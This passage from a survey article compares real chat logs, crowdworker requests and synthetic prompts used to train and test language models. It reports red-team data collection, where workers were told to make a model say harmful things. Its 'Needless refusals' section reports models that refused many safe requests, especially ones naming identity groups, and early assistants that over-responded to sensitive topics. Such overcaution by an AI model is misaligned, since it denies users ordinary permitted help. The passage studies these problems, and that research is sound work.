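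Self-expression stayed mostly below 10% of the Australian conversations until late 2024, then climbed to 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June. Ma and colleagues suggest that people were broadening their use of ChatGPT, but a burst of repeated messages seems a likelier explanation. The rise falls in the period when Hicke and Tomlinson found WildChat filling up with templates, and conversations labeled as greetings and small talk averaged barely more than one turn. In OpenAI's 2025 study, relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages and games and role-play 0.4%, according to a summary from the United Nations University. Some of the users may not have been in Australia, since 11.3% of the conversations were in Persian and 3.1% in Yoruba.

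The share of requests that involve programming varies widely between products. Programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study. In Anthropic's first report on the economic uses of its assistant Claude, published in February 2025, about 37% of conversations were classed as computer and mathematical work, a somewhat broader category. WildChat's share lies between the two, and coding and software were the most common subjects in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Some of the difference comes from what the companies count. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), the company's usage data cover only consumer plans and leave out its coding agent Codex and its business and education products. Even so, simulated users that matched ChatGPT's traffic perfectly would be a poor match for Claude's.

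Erotic and pornographic content is the most conspicuous feature of the public logs. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that recent company reports don't mention it at all. WildChat may well exaggerate the demand for it, but without official figures nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

Despite these differences, WildChat is somewhat useful as a substitute for private traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that WildChat gives a rough idea of which kinds of misbehavior will be common in ChatGPT, though recent ChatGPT conversations give a more accurate one.

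### What people reveal without being asked

Mireshghallah and colleagues used WildChat to study what people disclose about themselves and others. They ran a commercial detector for personal information on 5,000 English conversations, each from a different IP address. The detector flagged more than 70% of them, even though WildChat's creators had already tried to remove such information. Most of the hits were names of people and organizations, and many of the names may belong to characters in stories. The detector also mistook some computer code for web addresses. The 70% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many people gave away something private.

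The detector found personal information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, because people pasted in material from their own lives and jobs. One user supplied a message about a negotiation that named the other party, and others left access keys for online services in their code.

The researchers also had GPT-4 look for sensitive subjects that such detectors ignore. It found hobbies and personal habits in 8.7% of conversations and healthcare in 4.1%. One person asked whether they were wrong to stop texting a girlfriend who had posted a video with another boy. Another said they were lonely and that their parents were divorcing. The researchers checked 20 conversations for each subject and found that GPT-4's labels were right 87% of the time on average, but they did not check how many cases it had missed.

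All these people had agreed that researchers could collect and share what they wrote, yet some still wrote about private matters. Some may not have understood what they were agreeing to, and others may have felt safe because the site didn't ask for a name. The consent screen may still have discouraged some private conversations, and people may also take their health questions to an assistant they use every day. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that an opt-in panel in the United States shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the most common main subject, accounting for about one in ten conversations.

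The material that real users paste in is harder for role-players and simulators to imitate than a jealous boyfriend or a lonely teenager, whom they could invent if told to. A real user may send a colleague's whole email with one line of instructions, leaving the assistant to work out who the people are and what has already happened between them. Someone working from a written task has only the details in that task, which its author usually chose because they matter.

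## Crowdworkers who write requests for preference data

The paid callers in Pittsburgh asked about journeys that researchers had chosen for them. Crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, have much more freedom when they write requests for preference data. They usually receive a sentence or two about the kind of conversation to have and make up the rest. OpenAI, Anthropic and a team led by Oxford University researchers have each published their instructions to workers, so outsiders can compare them with the requests the workers wrote.

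### Contractors and customers in InstructGPT

OpenAI wanted its GPT-3 model to follow instructions, but people rarely sent it any, presumably because it followed them badly, so the company had contractors write the first requests for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three assignments. Contractors had to "come up with an arbitrary task", write an instruction with several example questions and answers, or write requests for uses that people had mentioned when applying for access to OpenAI's models. To protect the applicants' privacy, another contractor first reduced their applications to vague descriptions, so the writers never saw the details of what any applicant needed.

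A model trained on this batch went online in early 2021. OpenAI then collected requests from customers who tried it on a test page, where the company notified them that it might train on what they wrote. Customers supplied a larger share of the requests at each later stage of training.

| Stage of training | Requests written by contractors | Requests sent by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 11,295 | 1,430 |
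| Training the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

OpenAI published labels for each stage but not for each group of writers. Each group's rate can still be estimated because the mix of writers changed so much between stages. In the imitation stage, contractors wrote 89% of the requests, and 0.9% of all requests had sensitive content. In the reward-model stage, contractors wrote 20%, and 6.9% of all requests had sensitive content. If each group wrote sensitive requests at the same rate in both stages, about 9% of the customers' requests were sensitive and practically none of the contractors' were. The same calculation for ambiguous requests gives about 9% for customers and 5% for contractors. These estimates are rough, partly because OpenAI changed its labels during the project. OpenAI had chosen its contractors partly for their skill at spotting sensitive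 material, yet they seem to have written almost none when they could pick their own tasks.

The real difference in ambiguity may be larger. OpenAI told contractors to skip any request whose task was very unclear, which probably kept some of the customers' vaguest messages out of the data.

Even so, the contractors' requests were useful for training. Ouyang and colleagues compared a model trained only on the imitation data with two models, each trained on about a million examples from collections of academic language tasks. On customers' requests, judges preferred the academic models' answers to the imitation model's 27% and 30% of the time. The contractors had also written the example answers, so their requests alone don't explain the result.

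### Asking for help or provoking harm

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic gave crowdworkers two separate tasks. In one, workers asked for help with anything text-based, such as editing a document or discussing a plan. In the other, called red teaming, they tried to provoke harmful answers. After each message, the worker saw two answers and picked the more helpful one or, when red teaming, the more harmful one. The conversation continued from the chosen answer, so helpful conversations tended to improve as they went on and red-team conversations tended to get worse. The project collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harm comparisons.

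Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, instructed workers to "make the AI behave badly" and get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Workers also had to avoid obvious profanity, keep to one topic per conversation and describe their plan before starting. In all, 324 workers in the United States produced 38,961 red-team conversations.

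Reviewers tagged a sample of 1,000 by the type of harm the worker wanted. The five most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, nonviolent wrongdoing such as lying or cheating, and bullying. None of these is sexual, whereas most of the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations that OpenAI's classifier flagged contain sexual content. The two sets of categories don't match exactly, but people told to make a machine say offensive things seem to think first of bigotry rather than the erotica that people mostly want when their own requests set off a classifier.

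Developers had trained more than 200 models on HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's data, by the time Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited it in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. The researchers used a program to group the texts in each half of the data by topic. The only topic the halves shared consisted of words that turn up in any conversation with an assistant, such as "want" and "help". Otherwise, the helpful half covered topics such as cooking, history and holidays, while the red-team half covered topics such as digital piracy, relationships and alcohol.

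### Three kinds of conversation in PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, paid 1,500 people £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models and rate their answers. Each participant had six conversations, two of each of three types, and chose the type before writing the first message. In unguided conversations, participants could talk about anything. In values-guided conversations, they were asked to talk about "something important to you or that represents your values", and in controversy-guided ones, about "something controversial or where people would disagree" in their community or country.

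These short descriptions strongly affected what people wrote. Controversy-guided conversations were more often about abortion, gender identity and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and values-guided ones about relationships, job hunting and religion. Unguided conversations were more often about popular culture, recipes and travel. Of the 22 topics the researchers identified, only climate change had no significant link to the type of conversation.

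Very few participants became abusive, even when they were invited to discuss controversial topics. Kirk and colleagues report a toxicity rate of 0.06%, about a hundredth of the rate for user turns in WildChat. The two projects may have used different classifiers, but that probably can't explain such a large difference. Participants had just filled in a survey about their background and beliefs, and knew that researchers would read what they wrote.

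### Requests that fit neither instruction

Instructions like Anthropic's might lead crowdworkers to write requests that are either innocent or openly hostile, with few in between. Logs of real conversations contain many that fall in between. For example, people ask about drugs without saying why, paste in a colleague's private emails without thinking about it, or want help with a slightly dishonest excuse.

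The lack of overlap in topics supports this view of HH-RLHF, as does Bai and colleagues' finding that a preference model trained mainly on one half of the dataset did much worse than chance on the other. The InstructGPT labels also support it, since contractors who could choose any task seem to have avoided sensitive ones.

But the red-team half is less uniformly hostile than its instructions suggest. Chehbouni and colleagues grouped its requests and found clusters for harmful pranks and for irrelevant requests. One worker asked whether time only flows forward, and another what the assistant would write in alphabet soup. Ganguli and colleagues found that attempts to elicit lying, cheating and similar wrongdoing were common and succeeded more often than the other common types, perhaps because they were subtler. Training gives the mild requests in the data the same weight as requests about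 violent crime.

The red-team half lacks people who make such requests for reasons of their own. A red-team worker who asks about teenagers and alcohol is hoping for a bad answer, but a parent who has just found a bottle in a child's bedroom might use nearly the same words. Although the helpful task allowed the parent's question, its workers mostly wrote about safer subjects. PRISM fills part of this gap, because its participants asked about divisive subjects without trying to provoke bad answers. But its instructions called for opinions and values, and gave participants no reason to be careless or a little dishonest.

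The size of the gap is uncertain because none of these projects applied the same labels for ambiguity or carelessness to both crowdworkers' requests and a public log. The InstructGPT figures come closest to a direct measurement.

### Needless refusals

Chehbouni and colleagues tested what models learn from the two halves. They trained three small models with no previous safety training, first on the helpful half alone and then on the full dataset. In a third version, they removed every example whose request contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then tested the models on XSTest, which includes unsafe requests and safe ones that look unsafe, such as a question about killing a computer process.

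| Model | Safe requests refused, helpful half only | Safe requests refused, full data | Safe requests refused, identity terms removed | Unsafe requests refused, full data | Unsafe requests refused, identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

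Adding the red-team half made all three models refuse many more unsafe requests, but they also began to refuse between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. Refusals depended heavily on which group a request mentioned. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe requests that contained "African American" and 20% of those that contained "older".

The requests are only part of the problem. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the answers that workers had marked as less harmful, and judged only 12% to be proper refusals or explanations. They classed 44% as failures, such as nonsense or a claim not to understand, and the remaining 44% as harmful, though less so than the alternative. A model can learn to say "I'm sorry, I don't understand" from the failed answers, and the researchers' search for phrases typical of refusals would probably count that as a refusal.

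Removing the identity terms comes closer to isolating the effect of the requests. It reduced refusals of safe requests in two of the three models, suggesting that these two had partly learned to treat the mention of a group as a sign of hostility. Refusals of unsafe requests also fell, so some of the improvement came from refusing less in general. The models are also very small and old by current standards, so the percentages can't be applied to today's assistants.

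Anthropic saw something similar in much larger models. Bai and colleagues report that early versions gave the same exaggerated response to "all remotely sensitive questions", and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Neither of the two tasks specifically called for an ordinary complaint about a bad day. Bai and colleagues attributed the problem to how they had collected the data. An assistant could score well on red-team requests just by declining, which is easy to learn. And because workers always continued with the more harmful answer, the data contained few examples of a thoughtful response once a conversation had become harmful.

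### Missed harms

The opposite error is to let a harmful request through because it doesn't look like the ones in the training data. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured this with 10,166 opening messages that people had sent to a public demo of the open model Vicuna. The researchers labeled the messages themselves, after a classifier had set aside those that were almost certainly harmless, and found 7.1% toxic. They then tested four existing classifiers on the human-labeled messages.

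| Classifier | Toxic requests caught | Flagged requests that were toxic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 11.7% | 84.3% |
| Perspective API | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 22.4% | 75.9% |
| HateBERT | 77.3% | 6.3% |

The first three classifiers missed most of the toxic requests. HateBERT caught most of them but wrongly flagged about 15 requests for every one it flagged correctly, so an assistant that relied on it would turn away many ordinary users.

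Lin and colleagues attribute these results mainly to where the training examples came from. People post opinions on social media, but they send chatbots questions and instructions, and they can ask politely for something vile. To test this explanation, they trained the same small model on different data. After training on six older datasets combined, the model caught 37% of the toxic requests, and half of its flags were right. After training on about 5,000 of the Vicuna messages, it caught 69%, and 76% of its flags were right.

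This is only indirect evidence about crowdworkers, because the older datasets consisted mainly of social-media posts and other text that didn't come from chatbot conversations. None came from Anthropic's red team, whose requests were at least addressed to a chatbot. The experiment shows that a few thousand real requests can be more useful than much more text that is toxic in a different way.

### Why paid requests come out differently

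Some of the difference comes from the assignment. PRISM's participants chose different topics depending on the type of conversation they were assigned, which also affected how the assistants ranked. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked high in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones, and Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. Real users often repeat the same requests, but Anthropic discouraged its workers from repeating themselves. Bai and colleagues suspect that, as a result, workers who did the task many times drifted toward more esoteric conversations.

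Another cause is that the writer often already knows the answer. InstructGPT's contractors wrote some of their instructions with a set of example questions and answers. OpenAI turned each set into several training requests by holding back one answer at a time and using the other pairs as examples, so the writer had already answered every request made this way.

Research on answering questions about pictures shows how the instructions given to crowdworkers can affect the difficulty of their questions. To collect the over 760,000 questions in the dataset described in *VQA* (2015), researchers asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to write questions about pictures. According to *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* (2016), the researchers tried asking for questions that would be hard for a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot",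 and chose the robot because it led to the most varied and difficult questions. They also showed workers the earlier questions about each picture and told them that the robot already knew the answers.

All these questions came from people who could see the picture. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, instead collected over 31,000 questions from blind people, who had each taken a photo with a phone and asked about it aloud. Many of the photos were poor, and the questions were more conversational and often could not be answered from the photo. Someone who can't see a can of food can't tell whether its label is in the frame, so they may ask about a label the photo doesn't show. The Mechanical Turk workers were trying to write difficult questions, but they had little reason to ask about something they could see was missing.

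Pay can also affect what people write. Anthropic paid its red-team workers on Mechanical Turk between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, so faster workers earned more per hour. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers reused a fill-in-the-blank sentence, changing a couple of words each time. About 50 workers produced 80% of the conversations, so a few people's habits strongly affect the data. The survey *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) warns of the same problem with questions about pictures, where workers who want to earn more per minute may ask about trivial details. Hourly pay reduces the incentive to rush but doesn't make workers curious. PRISM paid by the hour and asked people to vary their conversations between two and ten turns, but conversations dropped off sharply after the second turn, the minimum.

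Finally, crowdworkers have little at stake in the answer. Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred answers with broken web links. Someone who needed the page would have clicked the link and complained in the next turn. Red-team workers who asked for dangerous technical instructions often couldn't have known whether the answer was correct, and nothing in the task depended on it.

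PRISM covers both what participants use language models for in their own lives and what they asked about in the study. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed them about their usual purposes, the most common answers were research overviews, at 49%, and professional work, at 37%. When they could choose any subject in the study, they leaned toward recipes, travel and popular culture. The comparison is loose because participants reported purposes while the researchers sorted conversations by topic, but people probably don't bring their unfinished work to a paid study.

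Psychologists use the term ecological validity for how well a study's conditions match the setting its results are meant to apply to. De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, propose a procedure that begins with people who would benefit from a language interface for some task, such as business analysts who now have to write database queries. Researchers record these people doing the task while a human operator secretly plays the part of the machine, so only the assistant, which doesn't exist yet, is simulated. They then train a model on the recordings and measure how satisfied the same kind of people are with it.

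By this standard, InstructGPT's customer requests come closest of the three collections, although people wrote them while experimenting on a test page, and OpenAI left out requests from its customers' finished products. Anthropic's workers both wrote the requests and judged the answers, so nobody with an outside need took part.

### What hired attackers are good for

Ganguli and colleagues used Anthropic's red team to discover, measure and reduce harmful behavior, not to imitate typical users. Some of the harms they cared about are rare. At ToxicChat's rate, a developer would have to read about 14,000 real requests to find 1,000 toxic ones, and far more to find many about terrorism. Paying people to attack models is much quicker, and it works well for comparing models under the same kind of attack. Ganguli and colleagues found this way that models trained with reinforcement learning became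 harder to attack as they got larger, while the other kinds of model they tested did not.

The same data can't be used to estimate how often an assistant will cause harm in use. Workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, but real users' toxic requests may not succeed at the same rate. In ToxicChat, only about a quarter of the toxic requests were deliberate attempts to trick the chatbot, while every red-team worker was supposed to be attacking. So multiplying the 35% by the 7.1% of real requests that are toxic, which gives about 2.5%, isn't a reliable way to estimate how often an assistant would fail. The 35% figure is itself uncertain, because reviewers who read the same conversations often disagreed about whether an attack had worked.

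Red-team data can miss rare harms too. Anthropic had trained its models partly on computer code, but Ganguli and colleagues found no attempts to get them to write harmful programs. The company's staff also found successful kinds of attack that don't appear in the workers' data.

When red-team requests go into training, their share of the data affects how cautious the assistant becomes. Bai and colleagues reduced the exaggerated responses by using a larger fraction of help-seeking requests in reinforcement learning. This added no examples of a delicate conversation handled well, so they also recommended having workers continue hostile conversations with the best available answer instead of the worst. An assistant could then learn to explain why it won't help and perhaps talk the person out of the plan.

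## Prompts written by models: the Nemotron-4 pipeline

A language model can write requests much faster than crowdworkers can, and it doesn't have to be paid for each conversation. In 2024 the chipmaker NVIDIA released Nemotron-4 340B, a family of open models fine-tuned mostly on synthetic data. The models are old now, but NVIDIA documented its method in unusual detail and published the instructions it gave to the model that wrote the requests.

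According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, NVIDIA's pipeline generated over 98% of the fine-tuning data, and people annotated only about 20,000 examples. Models may have written a smaller share of the requests, because NVIDIA also used requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT and presumably counted a real request with a model's answer as synthetic.

The pipeline built on earlier methods, which *From Real to Synthetic* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes. Self-Instruct introduced the idea of having language models write the instructions. Alpaca used it to turn 175 example tasks into 52,000. UltraChat drew its subjects from Wikipedia to cover more fields, and Evol-Instruct had GPT-3.5 rewrite existing requests to make them more complicated.

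### From a topic to a request

NVIDIA used models to write prompts so that it could control the mix of tasks, topics and answer formats, which a log of real requests doesn't allow. The first generator was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral. NVIDIA asked it for broad topics covering daily life, the world and science, and then for subtopics of each. Staff added some topics they had collected by hand, for a total of about 3,000.

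Mixtral next wrote questions about each topic, such as "What is machine learning?" These drafts were usually very short, so NVIDIA had Mixtral revise them into requests of two to four sentences. The revision could add background, explain why the question mattered or ask for a particular style of answer. Writing tasks went through the same two steps, starting from a topic and a type of document, such as a newsletter.

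For questions about a text, Mixtral received a web page and wrote a task to go with it. It wrote mathematics and programming problems around some 17,000 mathematical and 12,000 Python keywords, sometimes for a stated level such as beginner. NVIDIA then randomly selected prompts and added format requirements that a program could check, such as an answer of exactly three paragraphs.

This process generates the question first and may add a reason for asking it later, whereas real users start with a reason and often don't state it. In the published instructions for generating these requests, NVIDIA never asks for one that is unclear, incomplete or harmful. It did separately generate requests that a language model can't fulfill, such as extracting names from a file it has no access to, and paired them with refusals.

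### One model on both sides

For its preference data, NVIDIA also made prompts with two user turns. The first turn came from a real ShareGPT user. An intermediate version of Nemotron then wrote the assistant's answer and the user's next question.

The conversations for imitation training had three turns, and a single model alternated between user and assistant. NVIDIA found that it had to give the model an explicit "personality" for the user's turns. It used three, each at most a few sentences long. One specified an ordinary follow-up question, another a complex one, and the third a concise, critical one with "a real-life tone". They describe the question more than the person, and none gives the user a mood, a goal or a gap in their knowledge.

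NVIDIA deleted polite phrases from the simulated user's turns to make them more lifelike. Its examples include thanks and an offer to help that begins with "Sure", where the model had apparently started writing as the assistant. Deleting such phrases makes the turns read better, but it doesn't make the simulated user any more likely to object to a bad answer.

NVIDIA computed the loss only on the assistant's turns and used the user's turns as context. In the last step, it scored the conversations with its reward model and discarded those below a threshold. This is a sensible way to remove bad answers, but it probably also removed many of the requests that the assistant found hardest.

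### Were the real requests harder?

NVIDIA compared its synthetic single-turn prompts with requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Mixtral answered both sets, and the reward model scored how helpful the answers were. Answers to the synthetic prompts scored higher on average, though the text doesn't give the size of the gap. NVIDIA reasoned that simple prompts are easier to answer helpfully, and concluded that the LMSYS requests were "more difficult and complex".

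This conclusion assumes that a score means the same thing for both kinds of request. The reward model's training offers some support for that assumption. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), people rated answers to 10,681 requests on a scale from 0 to 4. More than 95% of the requests came from ShareGPT, so the reward model did not learn to score answers from synthetic prompts. It also learned to predict the ratings, not just which of two answers was better, which makes its scores easier to compare across requests.

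Wang and colleagues removed non-English requests and those containing code because they didn't expect their annotators to be able to judge the answers. They also told annotators to skip questions about the assistant itself. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains many languages and plenty of code, and people trying out a new model probably often ask it who made it. The reward model had little basis for scoring such requests. Its 92% accuracy on a standard test doesn't remove this doubt, because that test compares two answers to the same request.

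Mixtral may have done better on the synthetic prompts because it was the first model used to generate them, rather than because they were easy for any assistant. A model asked for questions about a topic will probably choose things it has seen a lot of text about. Having an unrelated model answer both sets of prompts would have been a fairer test.

Low scores could also come from refusals of unsafe requests. NVIDIA removed flagged LMSYS requests from its imitation data but kept them in its preference data, and it doesn't specify which set it used in the comparison. The effect is probably small, since if the model refused 5% of the requests and those responses scored 0 instead of 3, the average would fall by only 0.15. Odd messages, such as fragments and riddles meant to test the model, may lower the average more.

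Even if the LMSYS requests were harder to answer well, that may be because some users were unclear about what they wanted rather than because their tasks were harder. An average score can't distinguish between these explanations. Length doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the human ratings in HelpSteer2 were only slightly lower for longer requests, with a correlation of −0.08. The comparison is reasonable evidence that Mixtral answered LMSYS users less well than it answered synthetic questions, but much weaker evidence that those users set harder tasks.

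### Making tasks harder on purpose

Developers who want harder synthetic tasks can ask for them. NVIDIA did this for programming with a method partly based on a coding version of Evol-Instruct. NVIDIA repeatedly altered a small set of good examples, had a model check the results, and ended up with about 800,000 examples.

Zhu and colleagues built SynthQuestions, a set of a million synthetic requests. They gave a model a web page and had it imagine a user with a motive for asking about the page, then write that user's request. A model judged the requests by seven criteria, including specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy. Before any filtering, 44.9% of the synthetic requests met all seven, compared with roughly 4% (29,000) of about 690,000 requests written mostly by people. The synthetic requests had an advantage, because the model that wrote them had been given examples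 from those 29,000.

By this measure the synthetic requests were far harder than the real ones, the reverse of NVIDIA's result. But specific requests meet more of the criteria, and the researchers discarded synthetic requests that met fewer than three of them, partly because such requests tend to be unclear. The method therefore produces difficult tasks but filters out requests that are hard to interpret.

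Two of their examples show the difference. In the synthetic one, a medical researcher asks how to design a genetic test for thyroid samples and explains exactly what is wrong with the existing test. In the other, apparently from a real user, someone pastes in an error log from a robot-navigation program and insists that the program's input has 111 values. The log shows 113, so an assistant has to notice that the user's account of the problem is wrong.

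More recent methods base synthetic requests on real ones. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Llama 4 was given some WildChat requests and questions that need factual knowledge, and wrote 7,000 requests that resembled both. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns real requests into templates. *SearchArt* (2026) keeps the style and practical purpose of real requests but makes the answers harder to find, for example by requiring a comparison of several sources. These methods should bring the wording and subjects closer to real use. It is less clear whether they also reproduce users' mistakes and omissions, since a developer who needs to check the answers has a reason to keep the questions well defined.

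Hussain and Nielbo's study of search queries, *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), shows how much the result depends on the measure of difficulty. They examined an assistant for the Danish national encyclopedia that answers only when its search finds relevant articles, and compared 1,000 real queries with three synthetic sets. GPT-5.2 wrote the first set from the articles, and GPT-3.5 rewrote those queries as keyword phrases for the second and as plain questions for the third. Real users typed short phrases such as "Human anatomy", while one of GPT-5.2's queries asked whether impressionism broke with earlier painting and requested a yes-or-no answer with reasons.

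Hussain and Nielbo report that the best ordinary search found nothing for 27.8% of the real queries. The search results imply a comparable figure of around 40% for synthetic queries in keyword style, so the real queries were easier for ordinary search. The paper compares the 27.8% with the over 90% of synthetic queries that seemed to need a language model's help with the search, but these two figures don't appear to measure the same thing. With a language model's help, however, the search found articles for more of the synthetic queries (93–95%) than the real ones (at most 86.4%), probably because every synthetic query started from an article, while real users also ask about things the encyclopedia doesn't cover.

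Models can write hard tasks, and a developer can make those tasks harder than most of what users send. But none of these studies measures whether synthetic requests are as hard to interpret as real ones.

### Diversity and adversarial content

Builders of synthetic datasets often aim for variety, and a plain sample of real users isn't always more varied. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model list lasting facts and preferences about each user, such as being a Java developer, and then measured how much users differed from one another. WildChat's real users scored 0.656, while three recent synthetic datasets scored 0.649, 0.689 and 0.706, with higher scores meaning more variety. Many WildChat users talked only about code.

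A group of 5,000 WildChat users scored 0.737, higher than any of the synthetic sets. The researchers chose this group partly for its diversity and didn't select from the synthetic sets in the same way. The result therefore shows that a developer can pick a diverse set from a large log, but not that real users are inherently more varied.

Facts about real users were also harder to extract. Human annotators judged 1,983 of the model's statements about 77 users and doubted or rejected 22% more of those drawn from real conversations. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the doubtful cases, and it classed over half as overgeneralizations, such as concluding that someone was learning French because they had asked for one translation. Other cases included mistaking a fictional cover letter for the user's work history. Annotators agreed only modestly, and some doubts arose because the excerpt they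 saw didn't contain the evidence. Still, testing an assistant only on synthetic users would probably overstate how well it gets to know people.

Synthetic sets can also lack adversarial requests even when a classifier flags them about as often as real ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.32% of SynthQuestions and 4.80% of the turns in sharetrawl, the collection of shared chats. But most of the flagged synthetic items, 3.60% of the whole set, concerned specialized advice, which Zhu and colleagues consider mostly not harmful in itself. Sexual content made up 0.059% of the set and self-harm 0.013%. By contrast, sexual content dominates the flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which NVIDIA used as a source of unsafe requests for its preference training.

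### Training the same model on each kind

Fine-tuning one copy of a model on synthetic requests and another on logged ones tests their value for training more directly. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) did this in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, using logged requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M and synthetic ones from Magpie. *Magpie* (2024) gives an assistant model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model continues by writing a request. For the LMSYS requests, they discarded the original answers and had newer models write replacements. They then trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set, with equal numbers of examples, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a test with 80 two-turn conversations.

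| Examples | Model that wrote the answers | Score, Magpie requests | Score, LMSYS requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,052 | Llama 3.1 405B for both | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| 200,000 | Gemma 2 27B for both | 5.82 | 6.50 |
| 300,000 | Llama 3.1 70B for Magpie, 405B for LMSYS | 6.40 | 6.54 |

Real requests gave better results each time. In the first two rows, the same model wrote both sets of answers, and Ma and colleagues attribute the gap there entirely to the requests. However, they cut the LMSYS data to the right size by keeping the examples with the best-scored answers. In the first row they kept about one in nine, so selection may explain part of the difference.

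OLMo 2 13B was a partial exception among the four models they trained. It scored 6.85 with Magpie and 6.49 with LMSYS requests, although the LMSYS version did better on the first turn. That Magpie set contained conversations with several turns, while the LMSYS set had only opening requests. The researchers also left out conversations flagged as toxic, so the experiment can't show what adversarial requests contribute.

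The quality of the answers mattered more than the source of the requests. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.15 when trained on LMSYS requests with the best of their original answers, and 6.82 with new answers from Llama 3.1 405B.

MT-Bench is a small set of test questions rather than a sample of what people send. Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing on real requests when they trained Llama 3 8B on various datasets and tested it on Arena Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. Arena Hard has 500 demanding requests from real users, more than half of them about coding. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 simpler requests. In both tests, a GPT-4 model judges the answers against a second set, written by an older GPT-4 model for Arena Hard and by the judge itself for AlpacaEval.

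| Training data | Who wrote the requests | Win rate, Arena Hard | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted for length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | Models | 3.6% | 8.3% |
| Evol-Instruct | Models | 5.1% | 8.5% |
| ShareGPT | Real users | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| WildChat | Real users | 8.7% | 14.6% |
| SocraticChat | A model trained to imitate users | 10.5% | 13.9% |
| SynthQuestions | Models, from web pages | 15.4% | 18.9% |

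WildChat did better than the two older synthetic sets but worse than SynthQuestions. The datasets differ in size and in which models wrote the answers, so the table can't isolate the effect of the requests. SynthQuestions also had an advantage on Arena Hard, because its builders had selected requests using criteria adapted from that test. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that a model must be trained on real requests to do well on demanding real tasks.

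The way requests are generated also affects how well the trained model performs. When Zhu and colleagues showed a model real requests and asked it for new ones, training on 100,000 of the new requests gave an AlpacaEval score of about 10.6. Training on the same number of requests built from web pages and imagined users gave 15.6.

In search, training on synthetic queries has worked slightly better than training on real ones. *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026) compared queries from Bing's logs with queries that a model wrote from documents. Each set was used with the same recipe to train the same retrieval model, which finds documents relevant to a query. The synthetic queries raised the model's average ranking score on a standard collection of search tests from 42.18 to 42.87.

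## Language models playing the user, compared with WildChat users

Training or testing an assistant on whole conversations requires a simulated user that can reply, usually a prompted assistant model. Mehri and colleagues measured how closely 24 simulators reproduced the behavior of WildChat users in 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. Twenty-two were prompted models, and two were trained to imitate people.

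### From conversations to groups of behavior

Each simulator received a prompt containing GPT-4o's summary of a real user's goal. The prompt also included a note that users make typos, are lazy about typing and give information over several turns, with an instruction not to overdo these habits. The simulator then talked to an assistant until it signaled that it had reached the goal or the conversation hit a length limit.

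Another model read every conversation, real and simulated, and described the user's behavior on six facets. Four cover how the user makes requests, responds to answers, provides background and communicates in general across the whole conversation. The other two classify what each message does, such as asking, informing or thanking, using two labeling schemes from dialogue research, DAMSL and SGD. The descriptions had to leave out the subject matter, so a Python program, for example, became "the target artifact".

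An embedding model turned each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorted the real and simulated descriptions together into 500 groups, which gave the share of real users and the share of simulated users in each group. To check that the groups were meaningful, the researchers showed 15 computer science students sets of three descriptions, two of them from the same group. The students picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

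### Measuring the gap

Mehri and colleagues compared the two sets of shares with measures from information theory. If P(c) is the share of real users in group c and Q(c) is the share of simulated users, the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(c) · ln [P(c) / Q(c)]

where the sum runs over all the groups. It is large when real users often do something that simulated users rarely do, which is low recall. The backward divergence, KL(Q ‖ P), swaps the two and is large when simulated users often do something that real users rarely do, which is low precision.

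Here is an example with three groups instead of 500.

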